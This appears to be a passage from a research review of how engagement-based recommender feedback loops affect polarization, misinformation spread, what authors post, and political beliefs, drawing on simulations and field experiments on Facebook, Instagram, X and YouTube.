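Whether an early lead grows depends on how strongly visibility responds to popularity. Rossi and colleagues contrast two earlier models. In one, by Bressan and co-authors, a product's chance of being recommended is proportional to its popularity. In the other, by Fleder and Hosanagar, the chance rises faster than popularity does. The recommender can distort the market and create hits only in the second model. For example, if two equally good songs have 60 and 40 plays and exposure is proportional to plays, the next hundred plays will split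 about 60 to 40, and the early lead neither grows nor fades. If exposure is instead proportional to the square of the plays, they will split about 69 to 31, and the lead will widen from round to round.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tested a political version of this loop on people. Participants saw ten news stories about the same event, each labelled left, centre or right, and clicked on one, which they could then like or share. In the underlying model, the chance of a click depends on the story's place in the list and on how well its stance suits the reader. A click adds 1 point to a story's popularity, and a like or share adds more. A personalization setting determines how much one political group's clicks count in the rankings that other groups see.

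The researchers first measured how people behave when the order of the stories is random. Among 432 participants, each step up the list made a click about 9% more likely, so people were roughly twice as likely to click the top story as the bottom one. People preferred stories that matched their own stance. Those with strong views liked or shared about half of the stories they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% for moderates and centrists. If a like is worth 100 extra points, a click by someone with strong views adds about 50 points to a story's popularity on average, and a click by a moderate or centrist adds 30 to 40. People with strong views therefore have more influence over what everyone in their group sees next.

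Another 1,534 people used rankings that changed with every click. Some saw a shared ranking that counted only clicks. Others saw rankings that ignored the other political groups entirely and rewarded a like or share with 100 points. In the shared ranking, centrist stories had an average position of 2.4 out of 10. In the personalized ranking for right-leaning users, they fell to 5.5, while far-right stories rose from 7.7 to 3.2. Both left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more often on extreme stories from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly.

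Each participant chose only one story per topic, so the bias built up in the ranking as one person's clicks changed what the next person saw. This could happen without anyone changing their opinion. The experiment introduced personalization and the reward together, so it cannot separate their effects, but in simulations based on the measured behaviour, personalization accounted for more of the effect. The simulations also predicted fairly well which topics would show the most extreme and polarized clicking. The statistical evidence is weaker than the 1,534 participants might suggest, because clicks within a ranking influence each other and there were only three independent rankings for each topic in each condition.

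Loops of this kind can also make people's choices more alike. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. They compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained every round on choices the recommendations had already influenced, and judged both against an ideal system that knew everyone's true tastes. Retraining made similar users' choices more alike without making the users better off. Users whose choices had become most alike tended to benefit least from the recommendations.

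That conclusion depends partly on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the person the algorithm considered most similar, and those pairings changed whenever it retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) used a nearly identical simulation but paired users by their true tastes. With the original measure, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal system did, but this was not true of every recommender with the new one. Both measures are reasonable, so the simulation supports only the claim that retraining can homogenize behaviour for some recommenders and by some measures, which is narrower than the claim in the title of Chaney and colleagues' paper.

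### Confirmation bias and the order of events

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing views, strengthens the loop by making people's feedback more one-sided. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) built a model in which they could vary the strength of this bias. If an item matches a user's interests moderately well, at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, she gives it positive feedback 75% of the time when the bias strength is 1 and 96% of the time when it is 3. The system then shifts its estimate of her interests towards the items she approves of and away from those she rejects.

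Tang and colleagues prove that recommendations "inevitably" become less diverse and users more alike. The proof concerns a simplified version of the model, in which each round multiplies a user's interest in a category by

1 + (speed of updating × strength of confirmation bias × category's share of all items)

This is a loop gain, and it is above 1 for every category, however weak the confirmation bias is. If speed times strength is 0.1, interest in a category with 30% of the items grows by 3% a round, and interest in a category with 10% of them grows by 1%. After 100 rounds, interest in the larger category has grown about 19-fold and interest in the smaller one less than threefold. Users who start with any liking for the largest category therefore converge on it, even if they initially preferred another.

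The result is inevitable only because nothing in the simplified model pulls interests back. In a fuller version, users also tend to approve of items regardless of taste, and their interests can settle if the confirmation bias is weak enough and the system updates slowly enough.

Researchers have also used simulations to study the order in which problems develop. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 users who follow one another, post their opinions and sometimes unfollow an account they disagree with and follow another instead. Users respond only to posts fairly close to their own opinions. The researchers compared a recommender that suggests posts closest to the user's opinion with one that suggests posts from accounts that share many connections with the user.

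When people change their opinions about as readily as they change whom they follow, the similar-opinion recommender tends to split the network before opinions diverge. Under the shared-connections recommender, opinions more typically diverge before the network splits. The similar-opinion recommender probably splits the network first because a post almost identical to a user's own opinion barely changes her mind, but gives her a like-minded account to follow in place of one she disagrees with. Under this recommender, individuals become isolated early, while polarization across the whole population arrives late and ends up stronger. Anyone who measured only the spread of opinions would likely miss the early division of the network.

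In the same model, reposting carries posts beyond an author's own followers. But users repost only what they already agree with, and reposting enlarges small differences of opinion that would otherwise have faded.

All these models represent opinions and posts as numbers, so a calm argument and an insult with the same stance have the same effect. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with language models that simulate the users. Each simulated user has an opinion and a degree of stubbornness, both described to the language model in words. At each step, one user writes a post, and the model determines how reading it changes each recipient's opinion.

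The researchers compared two kinds of recommendation, one that adds new connections between users and one that shows individual posts to people outside the author's network. Average polarization and extremism were higher with recommendations than without, by at most 0.12 on scales from 0 to 1. This small increase is hard to attribute to a feedback loop, because the new connections are all added before the simulation starts and don't change in response to what users do. Users also see more posts with recommendations than without, so part of the increase may come from the extra posts rather than from how the algorithm chooses who sees them. The simulated users are language models with no memory of earlier posts, so they cannot tire of hearing the same thing. It is also uncertain whether a model told to be stubborn changes its mind as a stubborn person would.

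### From a model to a platform

If simulated users polarize, the simulation's assumptions are enough to produce polarization. Whether a platform polarizes its users depends on whether those assumptions are true of real users, and some of the most important ones are doubtful.

Most of the opinion models assume that people engage with what they agree with and then move towards what they see. De Pasquale and colleagues note that people also engage with posts they find offensive or enraging, as the replies on X suggest. Suppose a recommender learned from such replies and showed every user the side she opposes. In their formula with α = 0.1, a user at 0.9 would move to 0.81, then to 0.73, and would eventually hover around the middle. Opponents would therefore converge under the same equation that drove two similar users apart. If hostile posts repelled people, opponents would move further apart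 instead. The formula cannot be used to determine which happens, because the modeller chooses the direction of influence.

How strongly a feed influences its users' opinions is just as uncertain. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured how people click, like and share, but the researchers who built the opinion models chose how far an item moves a user. Field experiments give a rough idea of the real effect. D'Ignazi and colleagues recount that changes to Facebook's and Instagram's feeds around the 2020 US election strongly affected what people saw but had limited short-run effects on their attitudes. This could mean that people take up little of what a feed shows them, so the gain is low and the bias soon levels off.

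It could also mean that the experiments ended too early. In the linear example, a loop with a gain of 0.75 covers 76% of the distance to its final level in five rounds. A loop with a gain of 0.95 covers only 23% in the same time, though it ends up five times as high. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how long a round lasts on a real platform.

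## How does the loop change what is posted and what spreads?

A post spreads through repeated rounds in which people choose whether to share it and a recommender system selects who sees it. The feedback loop connects these two steps because the system uses past sharing to predict which posts will do well. The loop also affects what people post, since they see which of their posts get likes and an audience and may write similar ones.

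### How a small advantage compounds

Each round of sharing multiplies a post's latest batch of viewers by

gain = chance that a viewer shares the post × new viewers per share

The loop gain can be calculated for a single post. Suppose 2% of viewers share a post and each share brings 40 new viewers. The gain is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, so the first 1,000 viewers lead to 800 more, who lead to 640 more, and the post eventually reaches 1,000/(1 − 0.8) = 5,000 people. The table compares this post with others that have a 10% advantage at one or both filters.

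| Advantage | Chance of sharing | New viewers per share | Gain | Total viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 40 | 0.80 | 5,000 |
| People share it more | 2.2% | 40 | 0.88 | 8,300 |
| The system shows it more | 2.0% | 44 | 0.88 | 8,300 |
| Both | 2.2% | 44 | 0.97 | 31,300 |

Either advantage alone raises the total by two thirds, but both together multiply it by six. The two middle rows have the same total, so you can't tell from the size of a post's audience whether people or the ranking gave it an advantage. Much of the evidence on false news has this problem.

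### True and false news on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of the subject, tracked stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 that six fact-checking organizations had rated true, false or mixed. About 3 million people spread them in some 126,000 cascades, or chains of retweets that start from one tweet. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after the researchers adjusted for the original author's followers, activity and account age.

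Accounts with many followers could not explain the difference, because the people who spread false news had fewer followers than those who spread true news. Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was the reason, so they compared the stories with tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days. The false stories were less like those tweets than the true ones were. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) later analysed 126,301 such cascades in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* and found that the emotional wording of the rumours also helped to explain the differences.

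Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that people, rather than bots, were responsible for false news spreading further and faster than true news. The difference remained when they removed automated accounts from the data, and bots had sped up both kinds of news about equally. This rules out bots as the main cause, but not ranking. Twitter introduced its ranked feed worldwide only in 2016, so users saw tweets in chronological order for most of the study period. That favours the human explanation, though the main analysis pools the years before and after the change.

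The finding also covers only single cascades, each starting from one tweet. True stories were more likely than false ones to start from over 1,000 separate tweets, so the finding doesn't show that Twitter's users saw more false news than true news.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false cascades of equal size and found that they had spread in much the same pattern. False cascades were deeper and broader overall because false stories were more likely to reach many people. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander concluded that demoting accounts with many followers, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains of people, would slow true and false news equally. He recommended making people less likely to pass on false stories, for example by encouraging them to consider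 accuracy before they share.

The reanalysis therefore leaves only a higher rate of spread at each step to explain. But that rate depends on both filters, so it doesn't measure the human share by itself. The shapes of the cascades are also somewhat uncertain, because platforms credit every reshare to the original author and researchers have to infer who passed a post to whom. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) found that different assumptions produce significantly different shapes. The size of a cascade doesn't depend on this inference.

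Platforms that don't rank posts by engagement offer better evidence of what people do on their own. For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected more than 10 million posts from January 2024 that linked to news sites. The posts came from seven platforms, including X, Bluesky, Truth Social and Mastodon, which doesn't rank by engagement. Fact-checkers, journalists and academics had rated the quality of 11,520 sites. The researchers compared posts by the same user, so differences in followers could not explain the result. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites received more likes and reshares. Links to the lowest-rated sites received about 7% more engagement than links to the highest-rated.

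This is far less than the 70% that Vosoughi and colleagues reported, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Theirs comes from individual claims that fact-checkers had picked out, and the true claims fact-checkers pick are not typical of true news. The smaller figure comes from comparing whole websites, and a poor site can publish an accurate story. Since the pattern also appears on Mastodon, people evidently give low-quality news some advantage without help from a ranking algorithm.

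On X, the only platform with data on views, lower-quality news was linked to more views, but this link was only a fifth as strong as the link to more engagement. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may limit the spread of low-quality posts because many users ignore them, or that the people who reshare them may have few followers. Across the platforms combined, high-quality news was also much more common and received far more engagement in total.

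### Outrage and misinformation

Outrage is a plausible reason why false stories spread. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, define it as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They analysed about 1.06 million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, and classified each link by the quality of its source. On Facebook, links from misinformation sources drew more "Angry" reactions. On Twitter, in the three comparisons that sorted sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy, the odds that a response contained outrage were 1.6 to 2.7 times as high for untrustworthy sources. The lowest figure came from the comparison in which the same users had posted both kinds of link, so differences in audience may explain some of the gap but not all.

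Links that provoked more outrage got more shares, whether or not the source was trustworthy. To find out whether outrage was the cause, the researchers showed 730 Americans true and false headlines, half of them chosen to provoke outrage, and asked how likely they were to share each one. People were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, and whether a headline was true made no significant difference. If this holds outside the experiment, false news may spread well because it is more often outrageous, and an equally outrageous true story would spread as well.

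Another 745 people judged whether the headlines were accurate. They could tell true headlines from false ones, and outrage had no significant effect on this ability, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. McLoughlin and colleagues infer that people sometimes share outrageous stories to show loyalty or take a moral stand, and that reminders about accuracy may therefore achieve little. This is a reason to doubt the remedy Ugander favoured. McLoughlin and colleagues' Facebook data only partly fit their explanation. Links with more angry reactions were shared more by people who hadn't opened them, but so were links with more of any other emotional reaction.

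Researchers quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) warn that outrage at an article's falsehoods may push it up the ranking. In the economic model of the feedback loop in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), giving likes and reshares more weight amplifies misinformation.

### How authors learn what to post

So far we have treated the posts as fixed, but people also change what they post in response to the loop. Likes and reshares reward some messages more than others, and the ranking partly determines how many people see a message and can like or reshare it.

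In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) looked for this learning in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half were less politically engaged and had tweeted about an airline passenger whom security staff had dragged off a plane. The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage. They tested whether likes and retweets for outrage on one day predicted more outrage on the next, allowing for how often the person tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received.

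If the feedback for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. This effect is small, and it was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. Brady and colleagues argue that the effect can add up over time and across a network, but they did not measure by how much.

People also learn by watching others. Users with more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own ideology, and their behaviour depended less on feedback. This might be because their feeds showed them what was normal, or because angry people choose to follow extreme accounts.

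Two experiments with 120 people each helped to separate these explanations. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network. For some, three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the rest, none did. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. People who had seen an outraged network at first chose outraged tweets almost five times as often as neutral ones, while the others at first favoured neutral tweets. Both groups chose outrage more often as the likes came in.

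In the second experiment, each group earned likes for matching its network, and those in the neutral network learned to post more neutral tweets. So people can also learn restraint if it earns likes. However, the researchers had told participants to maximise likes, and many real users care more about other things. The study also measured only what people wrote, and someone can write an outraged tweet without feeling much outrage.

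### Does ranking change the supply of misinformation?

If authors learn from rewards, a ranking system may gradually change the whole pool of posts that feeds draw from. Clementson (2026) makes this argument in a commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" that rewards some messages and from which authors learn what spreads. On this view, ranking could do serious harm even if a ranked feed barely changes its reader's opinions.

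The argument matters for experiments in which researchers change some users' feeds for a few months. AdNews' *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026), for example, reports on one that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% without a measurable effect on beliefs. Both groups in such an experiment read posts by the same authors, who have no reason to change what they write when a tiny fraction of their readers get a different feed. Suppose that years of ranking have raised the share of misleading posts on a platform from 2% to 4%, and that the ranked feed shows 5%. Users who switch to a chronological feed see 4%, so the experiment finds a difference of one percentage point. The full effect of ranking is three points, but two of them affect both groups equally and don't show up in the comparison.

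The supply of posts can also change without any author learning from feedback, if authors who provoke people gain followers and post more while others lose interest and leave. If provocations start at 10% of posts and their number grows by 5% a month while the number of other posts stays constant, they will make up 11% of posts after three months, a change a researcher could easily miss, and 26% after two years.

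The argument fits any null result from an experiment on readers, so testing it requires a prediction that could fail. The obvious one is that authors change what they post after a platform changes what it rewards. Juliane Lischka and Marcel Garz tested a version of this using the posts of 37 established German news outlets over 54 months. Twitter's switch from a chronological to a ranked feed did not lead to more clickbait, which had already been increasing under the chronological feed. Engagement rose as outlets used more clickbait, but fell once it exceeded about 21% of posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. Readers' patience may thus limit how far such a change can go.

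This is only moderate evidence against the argument, because established newspapers have reputations to protect, clickbait need not be false, and the outlets were already writing for Facebook's ranked feed. The findings of Mosleh and colleagues raise a different objection. If low-quality news earns extra engagement on Mastodon too, authors would have some incentive to supply it even if every platform stopped ranking posts.

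X recently increased the weight of replies between mutual follows, which could provide a better test. If rewards shape what people post, authors who depend on strangers should have become less provocative over the following months, compared with authors whose readers are mostly mutual follows. If both groups lost or gained reach as expected and neither changed its writing within a year or so, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

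A deliberate experiment would have to change the feeds of whole communities, so that an author's usual readers all reward different posts than before. Bluesky makes part of this possible because it lets outsiders build feeds. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes an eight-week experiment there around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned users to feeds with different rankings and asked them every week to estimate how common toxic political posts were and how acceptable other users found them. This design can detect whether a feed changes people's idea of what is normal to post, but it is less suited to detecting a change in rewards, because most of the people who might like a participant's posts were not in the study.

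### AI-generated posts

Generative models could change the supply of posts faster than human learning does, because they make posts very cheap to produce. Suppose one post in 1,000 takes off and earns $10, so the average post earns one cent. Nobody would spend a dollar's worth of time writing each one, but someone who can generate them for a tenth of a cent each gets back ten times the cost, even if almost all of them fail at both filters.

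Generative models also make it easier to find out what spreads. A spammer can publish a hundred versions of a story, see which gets the most engagement and have the model write more like it. The daily change of 2–3% that Brady and colleagues measured is a poor guide to how quickly such accounts can change, because a person's habits and convictions don't slow them down.

The marketing scholars Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu studied competing creators with a mathematical model. If AI tools improve low-quality content only modestly, the model predicts that an influx of such content will crowd out high-quality content, leaving consumers worse off and reducing creators' total profit. Surprisingly, the predicted effect is stronger when the platform screens for quality. To measure the effect on a real platform, researchers would have to count views as well as posts, because the number of posts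 could double while almost nobody sees the new ones.

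## Do ranked feeds change political beliefs?

Ranked feeds can change people's opinions on particular political issues, but in experiments they have had little or no effect on which party people support or how much they dislike the other side. Opinions changed most clearly when researchers switched X users from the chronological feed to the ranked one. Switching people the other way on X, Facebook or Instagram had no detectable effect on their opinions.

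### The Meta experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, 17 academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, one removed reshared posts, and one showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources.

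Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that people spent less time on both platforms when their feed was chronological. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, people who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group.

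The content changed too. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, political content rose by 15%, and uncivil content fell from 3.2% to about 1.8%. Yet the researchers found no significant change in participants' political knowledge, their opinions on issues or their affective polarization (how much warmer they felt towards their own political side than towards the other). The experiment was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations (SD), so any effect it missed was probably very small.

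Removing reshared posts also had no significant effect on participants' political attitudes. It cut political news in their feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, and it left them knowing less about the news.

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they did not know why. They suggested that three months might have been too short, that people had been using the platforms for years, and that people also got information elsewhere. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports another of the researchers' explanations, which is that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the ranking could influence what those friends posted and reshared.

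### How common are echo chambers?

The third experiment tested the popular idea that people are politically divided because they hear mostly from their own side. This situation is called an echo chamber, whether it results from an algorithm or from the friends people chose. A filter bubble is an echo chamber created by an algorithm that ranks posts by predicted engagement and so fills a feed with views the user already holds.

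Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023) describes what all adult American Facebook users saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing political views. About 21% of users got at least three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and 23% got less than a quarter. So echo chambers exist on Facebook, but most users aren't in an extreme one. Most of the content from like-minded sources wasn't political, and a like-minded friend may, for example, mainly post holiday photos.

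Ranking seems to explain only a small part of this like-mindedness. According to Iyer, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the ranked feed and 48.1% of the chronological one in the experiment with chronological feeds. The ranked feed also contained slightly more from the other side, 20.7% compared with 18.7%, whereas a filter bubble should contain less. It contained less from sources in the middle. The rest of the like-mindedness came from the friends, pages and groups that people had chosen, though Facebook's recommendations may have influenced some of those choices.

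The evidence for a filter bubble is stronger for political news. The news links that liberals and conservatives saw overlapped less than the links they could have seen, and the links they clicked on, liked or shared overlapped even less. Both the ranking and the users' own choices therefore added to the separation.

Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested whether like-minded content polarizes people in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For a randomly chosen group of them, the researchers reduced the share of the feed that came from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources in the middle rose more. Participants engaged with the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate, which offset some of the change. The researchers found no measurable effect on affective polarization, ideological extremity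 or belief in false claims. However, these users still saw 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group, so the experiment shows only that partly reducing like-minded content for three months has little effect on these outcomes.

### Meta's changes to its ranking during the study

The Meta experiments compared altered feeds with Facebook's own ranking, which was unusual at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of research partnerships between academics and platforms, makes the same criticism of all the original papers.

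Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi's team concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of that difference.

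If the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% and didn't affect the chronological feed, the usual ranked feed would still have contained less of it than the chronological feed, but about 22% less instead of 41%. This calculation is rough, because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently and their periods don't match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election misinformation could have distorted their estimate.

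*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the study's researchers stand by their results and point out that they had warned against reading as much into them as Meta did. Jackson helped write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 measures. Meta withdrew several of them by early December, before the experiment ended, and reinstated them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, so the control group didn't have the same algorithm throughout.

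This criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but it also weakens the finding about attitudes. If Facebook's usual ranking makes people more hostile, an experiment whose control group saw an unusually mild version of it would underestimate the effect. But the milder control isn't evidence that the usual ranking polarizes people, and nobody has repeated the experiment without the emergency measures.

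### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment that didn't depend on the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, about 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one.

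This amounts to two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed switched it off. The table shows the percentages at the end for each group.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
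| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and 7.4 points more likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky negatively. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question, for example. But an index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, a shift that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004).

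Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change any of these outcomes. That half of the study had about three times as many participants as the other half, so if opinions had moved back by as much as they moved when the algorithm was switched on, the researchers would almost certainly have detected it.

Neither switch significantly affected partisanship or affective polarization. A measure combining these two outcomes changed by less than 0.01 SD in both cases. People could apparently become more sceptical of the Trump investigations without becoming more Republican or liking Democrats less.

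Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. The sample is too small to compare the groups reliably. But if the pattern is real, the algorithm may have pushed the parties further apart on these issues even though it didn't increase their dislike of each other.

### Why opinions didn't move back

The researchers explain the effect partly by what the algorithm showed people. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 22% of those in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11% and 27%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. The ranked feed was therefore more conservative than the chronological one, though it still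 contained more liberal posts than conservative ones.

People who switched the algorithm on then followed more activists who were conservative, but not significantly more who were liberal. The algorithm had increased posts by both groups about equally, so its selection doesn't fully explain the change in whom people followed. How people responded to the posts must have mattered too, but the study doesn't establish why they responded so unevenly.

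New follows also change the chronological feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm, conservative accounts' share of people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher, or about 60% higher, than among people who had never switched it on. This estimate is based on the few hundred people who ran the extension, and the plausible range is 2.6 to 15.5 points. The researchers had found no such difference between the groups before the experiment. Anyone who went back to the chronological feed would therefore still see some of the algorithm's effect there.

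Switching an algorithm off is therefore a poor test of the effects it has already had. A long-time user who switches from a ranked feed to a chronological one still follows the accounts she found through the algorithm, and probably keeps many of the opinions she formed while reading them.

The figures in the table are what one would expect if the algorithm changes opinions within weeks and the change lasts. On all three political questions, people who had just switched the algorithm on gave answers close to those of long-standing users of the ranked feed, and only people who stayed on the chronological feed gave noticeably different answers. However, the resemblance could be a coincidence, because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest to begin with.

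Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people leave a platform offer some further support. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced a broad measure of political polarization, though not affective polarization specifically. Deactivating it before the 2020 election may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts along with the ranking, so it could have effects that switching to a chronological feed doesn't. It also removes advertisements, friends' posts and hours of screen time, any of which could explain the results.

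The weakest step in the explanation is the link between follows and lasting opinions. The algorithm changed both, but this doesn't prove that the follows made the opinions last. The researchers inferred that the algorithm's effects last by comparing different people. They didn't switch the algorithm on for chronological users and then off again. Doing so, and surveying those users again a few months later, would test directly whether the effects last.

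### How far the results from X can be trusted

The most serious limitation is that participants had chosen their original feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and better educated, and they used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the two groups more alike in such respects, and the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained. They could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. People who deliberately avoid an algorithm might respond to it more strongly than people who have never thought about it.

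The researchers also relied mostly on participants to report whether they had used the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The researchers could check this for participants with the browser extension, and 89% of them were on the right feed. People who ignored their assignment would normally make the two groups more alike, so they are more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one.

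Finally, the experiment covers one platform in one summer, after Elon Musk bought it but about a year before he endorsed Trump. X could have changed its ranking during those weeks without telling anyone. Bagchi and colleagues raised the same problem about Facebook. The participants were regular users, and the effect on people who rarely open the app is probably smaller.

Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the study rigorous but were cautious about generalizing its results. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, said that a seven-week study cannot show the effect of years of exposure, and that the results apply only to X. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán noted that the results do not cover people who are new to the platform. The philosopher Belén Laspra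 thought the study's most important contribution was the idea that an algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow.

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi called the results "complementary rather than contradictory" to those from Meta. He thinks X's algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in this setting happened to be more conservative, so elsewhere it might favour the left. He also thinks the effects came from amplification rather than direct persuasion, but the experiment can't cleanly separate the two. Showing people more posts by conservative activists may change their opinions because some of those posts are persuasive.

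### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

If a ranked feed affects political beliefs partly by changing whom people follow, brief exposure to biased recommendations should have less effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied brief exposure in four experiments with 8,883 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage.

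In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their opinions and returned a week later to watch videos. Each began with an assigned video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched and one took the opposite side. The rest got two from each side. After a session of 15 to 30 minutes, they all answered questions about policy, their feelings towards the parties and their trust in the media.

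The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but did not detectably polarize their attitudes. The fourth experiment tested a "rabbit hole," in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Audits with automated accounts have produced mixed evidence on whether YouTube's recommendations do this. Liu and colleagues assigned people to sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and again found no substantial difference in attitudes. The first video did affect the opinions of ideological moderates in some cases, so the material could change minds.

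Switching between the two recommendation systems may have changed a typical session by only about half a video. Suppose a viewer picks four videos at random after the first. With the balanced system, two of them on average will take the first video's side. With the slanted system, only about 2.5 will, because whenever she picks a video from the other side, the next recommendations lean that way too. A viewer who always wants her own side can choose it under either system.

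Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of susceptible people. Their experiments count against the claim that a few partisan recommendations quickly radicalize the average viewer, but they don't test a slower process in which people subscribe to a channel and watch it for a year. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment in which prompts led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news, again without a detectable effect on their attitudes. That is better evidence against a slow effect, although the experiment made people's news more balanced rather than more slanted.

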